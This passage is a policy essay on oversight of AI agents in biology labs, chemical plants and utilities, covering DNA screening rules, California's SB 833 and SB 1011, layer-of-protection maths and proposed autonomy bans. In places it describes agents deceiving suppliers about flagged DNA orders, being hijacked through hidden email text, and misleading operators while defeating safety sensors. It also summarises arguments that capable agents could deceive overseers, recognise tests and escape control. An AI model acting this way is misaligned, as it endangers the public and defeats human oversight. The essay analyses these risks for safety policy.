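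The U.S. DNA screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on nuclear and biological threats, writes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a laboratory that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI.

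The requirement for benchtop machines is particularly well suited to agents. New machines must reject any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This safeguard applies whether a scientist or an agent sends the job and, like a broker's automatic order limit, doesn't depend on a person watching.

The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover private companies or individuals who receive no federal money, although suppliers may decide to screen everyone for simplicity. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new machines but not to the many already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening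 as real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get enough money to do its part.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which asked Congress to require screening by law. The letter says that many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, and argues that records can help when no single sequence would raise concern. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into one that covers every supplier, and to pass it early in the session that begins in January 2027.

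### Where an agent's order can escape the checks

Customer checks establish who holds an account, so an agent that orders through a university's account is identified as the university. The supplier may not know that no person decided to place the order. Screening the sequence would still work, since it examines the order itself. But if the supplier emails to ask why the laboratory needs a flagged sequence, an agent with access to the inbox could write a convincing answer. Suppliers could deal with this by insisting on speaking to a named scientist about any flagged order.

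In the Ginkgo project, having people buy the materials was also an accidental safeguard. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients in its notes, so many that people asked it to rank them, but they still decided which ones to buy and did the purchasing. A laboratory that lets its agent order supplies directly would save some time but lose one of the few points at which a person naturally stops to ask what the agent would use an item for.

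The new US policy covers the sale of DNA and DNA-making machines, so it doesn't require cloud laboratories to check who is ordering other kinds of experiments, or why. Cloud laboratories have good reason to set such rules themselves, because an accident could hurt their staff or damage their equipment. But a careful laboratory may lose customers to one that asks fewer questions. NTI reports that the policy's preamble describes the same problem among DNA suppliers.

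Another US policy, issued in July 2026, ends federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), purely computational research mostly falls outside this funding ban, even if it produces designs for new biological agents. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make them. An AI agent that only designs is therefore under fewer restrictions than one connected to laboratory equipment. A ban on direct control would make the same distinction, which makes sense only if somebody properly checks the designs before they are made in a laboratory.

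An outsider could also take over an agent or a laboratory's account. Biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own in the United States, and in September members of Congress from both parties proposed that CISA strengthen the industry's protection against cyberattacks (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*).

### What is law and what is voluntary

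Rules on containment are older and stronger than rules on screening. Containment uses measures such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and controlled entry to keep hazardous material from escaping. It protects people whether a student, a robot or an agent makes the mistake. It has to be in place before the experiment starts, so the law requires laboratories to assess the risk first.

| Restriction | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
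|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027; otherwise voluntary | Voluntary, under government guidance published in 2024 | The Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025 |
| Risk assessment and containment | Law for listed pathogens and toxins; condition of funding for much other genetic research | Law for genetically modified organisms | Law for genetically modified micro-organisms |
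| Biosafety committee review | Condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health for genetic research | Part of the legal system of risk assessment | Depends on national law |
| Lists of procedures that an agent may run | Up to the laboratory | Up to the laboratory | Up to the laboratory |
| Sign-off on an agent's experiment by a named person | Up to the laboratory | Up to the laboratory | Up to the laboratory |

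The UK's containment rules are in the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, and the EU's are in Directive 2009/41/EC, which member states apply through their own laws. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

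Only the measures in the last two rows of the table deal with agents directly, and they are voluntary everywhere. A biosafety committee normally reviews a project before it starts, so if an agent changes the experiment every day, the robots may be doing something quite different three months later from what the committee approved. A committee could instead approve a range of materials, quantities and procedures, and require the laboratory to return for review before the agent goes outside that range. The Ginkgo project worked roughly this way, since staff had written every procedure and software checked the quantities.

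Laboratories still have to set the limits correctly. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard lets users describe a device in plain language, including facts that the device's software doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The standard's software produces a reference file that lists what the agent can adjust and the safety limits that apply. Zhu and Cai point out that the software can't guarantee the description is complete. If a user forgets to mention that a centrifuge has an old rotor with a lower maximum speed, the agent will receive a limit that is wrong for that machine.

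### What strict limits would cost science

The main scientific argument against strict limits is that automation speeds up research. OpenAI, in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", meaning that researchers learn by repeating experiments and can't repeat them fast enough. Anthropic reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to run one type of experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the dose, about three times faster than before.

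Pausing for approval would slow research less when each experimental cycle is long. In the Ginkgo project, the mixtures usually stayed warm for 20 hours, and each round took weeks. One person would have needed about three days to review the 146 plates in the first and largest round, at ten minutes each. This would have delayed the work, but two or three reviewers could have done most of the review while earlier plates were still running. By contrast, an agent that adjusts a laser several times a minute would lose most of its advantage if it had to wait 30 seconds for each approval, and no one would be much safer.

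The second argument is reproducibility, the ability to repeat an experiment and get the same result. Robots follow the same procedure at any hour, and the software records what they did. Google's system keeps video and a log of every action, which most people working by hand don't. Pauses can undermine this consistency. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some mixtures stayed warm for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Samples that wait overnight for approval could differ from those that a scientist approves at once, and researchers might mistake the difference for a real finding.

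The best time for approval is therefore before a run begins, when the ingredients can usually stay in the freezer with little harm. Once the run has started, automatic limits and a safe stop procedure are more useful than requests for permission. Requests during a run do make sense for experiments with dangerous pathogens or toxins, because a second look is worth losing a sample to the delay, and there are few enough of these experiments for someone to examine each one properly.

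### Testing whether an agent is safe in a laboratory

An agent's knowledge of a subject is a poor guide to whether it has the good judgement about safety that would let a laboratory rely less on people. Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 study that tested language-model agents on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny probe across it. Models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably run the instrument well. Small changes in how the researchers formatted a request also affected the results. The agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

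A written safety exam for agents could therefore be misleading. An agent might correctly answer that nobody should open a spinning centrifuge, and still send the command to open one during a long task. The microscope study tested competence more than danger, so it can't show how often an agent would do something hazardous, but it does suggest that a test has to include operating the equipment.

A laboratory that plans to use one language model to review another's experiments should also test the reviewer with planted hazards first, as it would a human overseer. In the first three rounds of the Ginkgo project, a second model acted as the head of a laboratory and scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. However, the second model was judging scientific promise, and safety may be easier to assess.

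Zhu and Cai propose testing in stages. The agent first works in a simulation, then controls real instruments with harmless materials, and then runs real procedures while an expert watches, with the conditions for stopping fixed in advance. Testers then deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting readings from two sensors. Only an agent that copes with these faults would run for longer without supervision. This kind of testing is much safer in a laboratory than in most other places, because testers can find out whether a robot spills liquids by giving it coloured water instead of something toxic.

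The preview of the Model Hardware Standard came without a common test of this kind. Anthropic said it would develop more safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard openly, and publish what it learned. Once the standard is open, anyone with a programmable instrument will be able to connect an agent to it, including people who work alone, have no biosafety committee and receive no federal funding that could be withdrawn.

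## Rules and safeguards for agents in chemical plants and utilities

Engineers at chemical plants and utilities have long assumed that every safeguard, including the person in the control room, will sometimes fail, and they estimate how often. This gives them a more exact way to judge an overseer than trading desks or laboratories usually have. The rules on AI in these industries are much less exact, and most are voluntary. California lawmakers have twice failed to pass a law requiring people to approve AI actions that affect critical infrastructure.

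### Where AI is used in a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts the site's equipment and networks into levels. The lower levels are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. CISA and its eight partner agencies used the model in their December 2025 guidance to show where companies use or could use AI.

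| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Their readings supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate one part of a process | Small predictive models that spot odd readings or help keep a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and software for one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including records of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
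| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

In the earlier example of a reactor whose temperature sensor reads too low, the sensor and the cooling valve are at level 0, the controller that moves the valve is at level 1, and the operator's screen is at level 2. Language models at levels 4 and 5 normally have no direct connection to the valve, but they could still affect it. For example, an agent in the business network might write the weekly production plan, which the plant's software automatically turns into targets for each reactor. If the agent plans too much output, the reactor's conditions change without anyone in the control room deciding to change them.

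Plants can also acquire AI through new equipment. Suppliers are building it into control devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, so an operator who replaces an old controller could introduce AI at level 1 without meaning to. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features and let the operator switch them off.

### What the joint guidance recommends

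The guidance is firmest about safety. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can fabricate information. Whether to shut down an overheating reactor is one such decision.

CISA is less strict about ordinary control, such as adjusting a temperature to save energy. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. In practice, ordinary control can be hard to separate from safety. For example, reducing a reactor's cooling to save energy becomes a safety decision if the temperature sensor has drifted.

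CISA doesn't expect a person to approve every adjustment. If AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for changes. If AI is actively changing the control logic, CISA suggests using thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person gets involved. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Two of the recommendations don't depend on a person paying attention. One is to send data out of the plant without giving the AI a way to send anything back. A program inside the plant sends copies of the readings to the business network, where an agent can analyse them. Some plants enforce this with hardware that can physically transmit in only one direction. If hidden text in a supplier's email hijacked the agent, the agent could give bad advice but couldn't open a valve.

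A one-way link is therefore a practical way to enforce a ban on direct control, and an inspector can check it much more easily than an operator's alertness. However, a person has to relay any useful advice back to the plant and may enter whatever the agent recommends, so the link stops a hijacked agent from acting by itself but not from misleading someone.

The other recommendation is to keep a way of running the plant without AI. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if someone maintains the older controls and the staff can still use them. CISA also recommends training operators to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

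The guidance is voluntary. CISA acknowledges that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of these industries, and that the international technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary business computing. Owners who follow the guidance therefore have no settled test for whether a particular agent is good enough.

### An operator as one layer of protection

Safety engineers have a method for working out how much each safeguard contributes, called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event will occur, such as a loss of cooling, and then the probability that each safeguard will fail when it is needed. If the safeguards fail independently, the engineers multiply:

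*accidents per year = dangerous events per year × chance that the operator fails × chance that the safety system fails*

Suppose a reactor loses cooling once a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. The safety instrumented system, which should then shut the reactor down, fails 1 time in 100. The result is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years on average.

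Engineers commonly assume that an operator will fail 1 time in 10 even with a clear alarm, knowledge of the right response and enough time to carry it out. This makes the operator less reliable than the safety system. The reactor would have an accident every 100 years on average without the operator, but every 10 years without the safety system.

The estimate also depends on how often the operator fails. At the 40% failure rate of the people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment, the reactor would have an accident every 250 years. That rate comes from volunteers approving purchases and emails, and the figure of 1 in 10 comes from responding to alarms, so neither shows how often a trained operator would fail when approving an agent's actions.

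### When the layers rely on the same agent

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. An agent that supplies information to several safeguards can violate that condition.

Suppose an agent reads the reactor's sensors and summarizes the readings for the operator. One sensor drifts, and the agent wrongly reports that the temperature is normal, so the operator does nothing. If the safety system has its own sensor and a fixed limit, it can still shut the reactor down. But suppose the plant also lets the agent recalibrate the safety system's sensor. The agent adjusts the good sensor to match the bad reading, and a single mistake has disabled both the operator's check and the automatic shutdown.

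If *c* is the share of dangerous events in which the agent defeats both layers, and the original failure rates apply to the rest, then one dangerous event a year leads to this many accidents a year:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001

| How often the agent defeats both layers | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 years |
| 1 event in 1,000 | About 500 years |
| 1 event in 100 | About 91 years |
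| 1 event in 10 | About 10 years |

An agent that misleads both layers in 1% of dangerous events makes accidents 11 times as frequent. Operators would be unlikely to discover this from experience, because with one dangerous event a year, the agent would fail this way about once a century.

The danger is greater if the same agent also runs the process, because its summary is most likely to be wrong during events it causes. For example, if it misjudges the temperature, it could reduce the cooling and then tell the operator that all is well.

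The safety system should be separate from the agent, with its own sensors and logic that the agent has no means of changing. The operator's screen should show at least some readings that haven't passed through the agent. This separation costs little in a new plant, but an owner can quickly undo it by later connecting an agent to everything for convenience.

A company that wanted to count an agent as an extra layer of protection, for example by having it watch for early signs of trouble, would have to show how often the agent fails. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 10, testers need 29 realistic tests in a row without a failure. For 1 in 100, they need 299. A simulator makes that many tests feasible, but the tests have to represent the faults that occur in practice. The company would also have to repeat them when the supplier changes the model, because the new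 version may fail in different ways.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing industrial alarms, gives target rates for each operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most a person can manage over a long period. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Before the explosion at Milford Haven, the two operators each received about 125 alarms every ten minutes.

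These targets are benchmarks for good practice and don't cover requests from AI agents, but a request takes at least as much attention as an alarm. If an operator receives the acceptable six alarms an hour and an agent asks for approval every five minutes, the operator has 18 interruptions an hour, or three every ten minutes. A law requiring approval of each action could therefore push operators beyond what their industry considers manageable and make them more likely to miss a real alarm.

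AI can add false alarms too. CISA advises owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real problems, which matters most when real problems are rare. For example, a model might check 200 pumps every day, with one pump a month about to fail. If it detects 90% of these failures in advance but raises a false alarm on 1% of its daily checks, it produces 60 false alarms a month. Staff would soon learn to ignore the model because only about one alarm in 68 would be real, even though it is right about healthy pumps 99% of the time.

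### What trials have shown

In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column in a working chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand. The system had learned this task by trial and error and could do nothing else. Language models have been tested on easier tasks. In 2023 Microsoft researchers used GPT-4 to control the heating and cooling of simulated buildings.

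Trials like these provide more evidence about normal operation than about emergencies. If a dangerous event occurs once a year on average, a 35-day trial has less than a 10% chance of including one. Introducing unexpected faults in a simulated plant would test emergency handling better.

Utilities have been cautious about language models. Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant, uses one to search its technical documents. CalMatters' *SB 833*, a collection of documents on a California bill, quotes the head of the tool's supplier as saying there is "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant ...".

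### California's bill on state agencies

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 833 in February 2025. At first the bill only declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight. In March McNerney replaced this with a requirement that a person monitor the AI in real time, and review and approve any plan or action before it took effect.

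The duties applied only to state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure. A later version added chemicals, water and nuclear reactors to the list of sectors, but a privately owned chemical plant would still have been exempt.

The approval requirement also became weaker. The March version exempted existing automated systems if a pause for approval would destabilise them. By July an agency could replace approval with periodic reviews whenever its own oversight staff found approval "substantially disruptive". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes this as necessary flexibility. Some flexibility was necessary, since a person can't approve each adjustment to a power grid. But the bill didn't require any other safeguard in place of approval, such as automatic limits, and a periodic review comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

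Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported the bill, arguing that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure and that agencies could have human oversight and still save money with AI. TechNet, which represents technology companies, led the opposition. It objected mainly to a separate provision that would have required any entity whose conduct could affect critical infrastructure to report harmful AI incidents, within four hours in the most urgent cases. TechNet said that the reports could expose confidential information and that the bill did not make clear who had to report or when.

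McNerney removed the reporting provision in July. According to committee staff, this seemed to settle the opponents' main concern. But it also made it harder to learn whether oversight works, because each report would have had to describe the state of human oversight at the time of the incident and how well it had helped detect or prevent the harm. Accident investigations provide such information only for a few disasters.

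The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July. Staff at the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deals with spending, then estimated that compliance might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The emergency services office alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year. The committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which ended its progress. Cost is a plausible reason, although the official history doesn't include one. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

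### California's bill on power and gas utilities

McNerney had already made a second attempt, according to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). SB 1011, introduced in February 2026, covered private as well as public electricity and gas utilities and came close to a ban on direct control. It would have required a person to approve every output of a high-risk automated system, and a licensed engineer to approve those that amounted to engineering decisions. It would also have barred such systems from carrying out actions on their own. Before using a system in operations, utilities would have had to test it for 18 months, with people approving all its changes.

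The difficulty was the definition, which included systems based on ordinary data analysis as well as AI. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned in their analysis of the bill, *SB 1011* (2026), that it would cover automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. It would also cover valves that shut off gas during an earthquake. A valve that waited for a person's approval would be more dangerous than one that closed by itself. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill's requirements "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems.

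McNerney agreed to rewrite the bill in April. Instead of requiring approval of everything, it told the state's utilities regulator to set standards for AI by 2028 and allowed the regulator to prohibit a model that would make service less safe, reliable or affordable. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists what these standards would have required of human reviewers:

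- They must have expertise in the part of the system that the AI affects.
- They must have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output.
- They must be able to reject or change that output without suffering for it.
- Their workflow, performance targets and other pressures must not make rejection impractical.

This is close to a legal version of the conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues, and it even addresses the reviewer's incentives. A utility would also have had to show that it employed enough reviewers for the checks to be more than nominal. An inspector could have examined staffing levels and performance targets, so these requirements would have been easier to enforce than a general demand for meaningful review.

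The bill's final version, from May, may have been weaker. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) still mentions human approval of high-risk and safety-sensitive AI, but not these conditions for reviewers.

The unions that sponsored the bill argued that a small error in a map or a control recommendation could cause a wildfire or a gas leak. They also feared that AI would displace the experienced engineers who keep the system safe. This second concern has merit even though unions have an interest in protecting jobs. A utility that loses these engineers also loses the people who could check an agent or take over from it.

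Opponents said the regulator wasn't equipped to judge AI models and might obstruct useful ones. California utilities use AI to find equipment that might start a fire and to spot smoke on camera, and early results are encouraging. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that even the new definition of AI could cover control systems that utilities have used for decades. Public utilities in Southern California objected that they would need a policy even if they used no AI, though writing one would not be a heavy burden.

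SB 1011 passed three committees by 13 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2. On 28 May McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and the full Senate never voted on it. SB 833 received a unanimous vote, probably in large part because it bound only state agencies and let them exempt themselves from prior approval, while SB 1011 would have given a regulator power over private companies.

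### A Montana law that lost its off switch

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure, even in part, to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. They can write the policy after putting the system into operation.

The Montana Legislature's original bill was much stronger. It would have required users to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year. These duties resembled CISA's advice on fallback but would have been legally binding. Lawmakers removed them before passing the bill.

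The remaining duty has large exceptions. It applies only if the AI makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. It also doesn't cover AI that gives information or recommendations in ordinary language, as long as the AI's terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A chatbot that advises a plant's operators would therefore probably be exempt, even if they always followed its recommendations.

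The Act also makes stricter rules harder to adopt. State and local authorities may restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. If a Montana county barred agents from controlling a private chemical plant, the owner could argue that an independent safety system would protect the neighbours just as well.

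### Chemical plants after the lapse of federal security rules

The US government used to have more power over security at chemical plants. From 2007, its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards, including one on cybersecurity. CISA inspected these sites and could order changes. There were about 3,200 of them in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

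The legal authority for the programme expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to take up the extension was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA can no longer make chemical companies assess their own security or fix the weaknesses it finds.

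The programme dealt with terrorism and never set rules for AI agents, but an inspector checking a plant's cybersecurity could have asked what software had access to the controls. An agent with an operator's credentials has much the same access as an employee, and an attacker who hijacked it would gain that access without having to get anyone hired. CISA can also offer less voluntary help than before. Its staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025, and the agency has cut back its site assessments and its support after cyberattacks.

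The hazard itself hasn't decreased. If each of the 3,200 sites had one reactor like the one in the example, with an accident every 1,000 years, the country would still have about three accidents a year. If shared agents reduced the interval to 91 years, there would be about 35 a year.

Under federal process safety rules, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to analyse their hazards and to review changes in technology or procedures before making them. Giving an agent control of a reactor would almost certainly count as such a change. Inspectors could therefore ask, under existing law, whether the company had checked that its safety system and its operators would still fail independently of each other.

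### The case for acting before agents are common

*Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, argues that governments and companies should strengthen AI's resilience now, before it becomes too embedded in infrastructure to change cheaply. The paper proposes applying established practices for introducing risky technology into critical systems. Its main precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

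The precedent supports early action on plant design, because separating networks is much easier before thousands of devices depend on the connection. It gives less support to detailed legal rules. SB 1011 showed that an early definition can easily cover equipment nobody meant to restrict, such as a gas valve.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply them increasingly need AI. They expect AI to replace some workers, leaving fewer people able to intervene. In a large blackout, a utility's staff could lose the agent they rely on to restore power because its data centre has no electricity either. The utility can switch the agent off for a shift on a quiet day to test whether staff could manage without it.

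## The case for and against barring direct control

California's SB 1011, as introduced, came close to a ban on direct control, and none of the main rules for finance, laboratories or chemical plants goes that far. People who want a ban may want to stop developers from building certain agents at all, or only to keep agents from connecting to certain systems, for instance by denying them any credential that can open a valve. The best-known academic arguments are for a ban on building, so they only partly apply to a bank or a refinery.

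### Risk that rises with autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people face more risk the more control they hand to an agent. It sorts AI systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths. At the third, it decides which function to run and how, and at the fourth, it decides how many steps to take. At the fifth, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

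The argument for drawing the line at agents that write their own code is that such agents can do things nobody thought to block. As long as developers supply all the code, they can block dangerous uses in advance.

The paper assesses how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Risk rises for nine of them. For the other five, including efficiency, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. That makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit. The evidence comes from product descriptions, news reports and earlier research, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't show by how much.

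The five levels are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is in a bank, because they don't measure which systems it can access. An agent that can only make payments ranks below one that writes code on an isolated computer. A ban on connecting agents to bank systems addresses this danger more directly than a ban on building them.

Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control. But in a 2026 paper with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh argue that supervising agents wears people down. If that is right, semi-autonomous agents are less safe than Mitchell and colleagues had assumed.

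### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If developers train such an agent to maximise a reward they can withhold, the agent would get more reward if it could stop them from withholding it. It therefore has an incentive to deceive its overseers or remove them from the loop. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planning agents in general have this incentive, however developers train them.

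Testers can't easily find out whether an agent would escape human control without giving it an opportunity to escape, according to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

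The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, because models from several companies entered real systems during tests that were supposed to be harmless. The incidents don't show that the models were hiding their intentions from the testers.

In a chemical plant, a long run of successful tests can show that a safeguard is reliable, provided it behaves the same way in operation as in the tests. A pressure switch does, but an agent that can recognise a test might not, so even a perfect test record wouldn't establish the agent's failure rate. This is a good reason to keep agents away from the safety system, so that engineers can still measure its reliability.

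A ban on connecting AI agents to financial, biological and chemical systems wouldn't fully protect people from the agents Cohen and colleagues worry about, because such an agent could work through other software or persuade people to act for it. The ban would do more to contain an ordinary agent that makes mistakes.

### Counting actions instead of computing power

A ban on building agents must identify which agents it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while working. Regulators can't easily count that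 computation, because several agents may work in parallel and one may reuse results that another stored.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without consulting a person. If experience shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions before consulting someone. The limit could count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. Developers would give a regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

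That evidence would be hard to collect because testers could only try a sample of the possible action sequences. An agent with 20 possible actions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions and 64 million of six, without counting differences in the amount and recipient of each payment.

A limit on how many actions an agent can take in a row would prevent only some accidents. Knight Capital's servers made about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped them almost at once. The same limit would not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which took a single message. Osogami assumes that developers can exclude individually harmful actions in advance, such as launching a nuclear weapon. This is harder with payments, because an agent uses the same function to pay $18,400 to a fraudster as to a supplier.

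The limit also creates work for an overseer. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and must stop after every 20, the overseer must do 30 reviews a day. An overseer who spends two minutes on each review has six seconds per action.

Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point and has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance. For banks and plants, the most useful part may be the list of permitted actions. A regulator that removed "change a safety limit" from a plant's list would in effect impose a ban on connecting.

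### The rule for nuclear weapons

The clearest precedent for reserving a decision for people concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before. An official Chinese summary made the same point, but formal talks on nuclear arms had stalled, according to Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for ‘smooth transition’*. The readout doesn't define human control or provide for inspections.

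American law contains a similar principle but stops short of a ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces a provision that makes it US policy for AI not to compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Several bills would go further:

- A 2023 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.
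- The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit the military from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. It argues that some decisions must stay with people however good AI becomes at making them.
- In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a categorical prohibition in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

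A rule barring AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons is workable partly because only nine states have these weapons, and their governments control them. The decision is extremely rare and easy to identify, particular people already have the authority to make it, and automating it wouldn't save anyone money.

| | Nuclear launch | Trading and payments | Laboratories | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
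| Operators | Nine states | Many firms and their customers | Many, but few handle the most dangerous pathogens | About 3,200 high-risk US sites in 2023 |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private | Public and private | Mostly private |
| Frequency of decisions | Almost never | Constant | Every experiment | Constant while a process runs |
| Gain from automation | Very little | Large | Large | Large for routine adjustments |

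Some decisions in these industries resemble a nuclear launch much more than everyday work does. A plant rarely needs to bypass its safety instrumented system, a laboratory rarely starts work on a new dangerous pathogen, and a bank rarely needs to loosen the limits on its own trading. These decisions can usually wait, and someone already has the job of making them, so reserving them for people would have few drawbacks. It wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In 2020, for example, Citigroup's staff loosened a trading control and then forgot to review it.

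The nuclear rule also leaves a gap because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. The Senate committee didn't adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, and Section 1638 describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning networks. Yet the danger in 1980, as Mitchell and colleagues recall, came from the warning system, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. If every warning had passed through the same faulty computer, a person would still have controlled the launch but would have had much less reason to doubt the attack. A plant operator who sees the reactor only through an agent's summary likewise has much less reason to doubt a false report.

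### What AI developers already forbid

AI developers restrict some automated decisions through their terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The 13 areas include critical infrastructure, national security, and financial activities and credit. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described the requirement as "appropriate human review". Under this wording, a company could count a quick click as a review.

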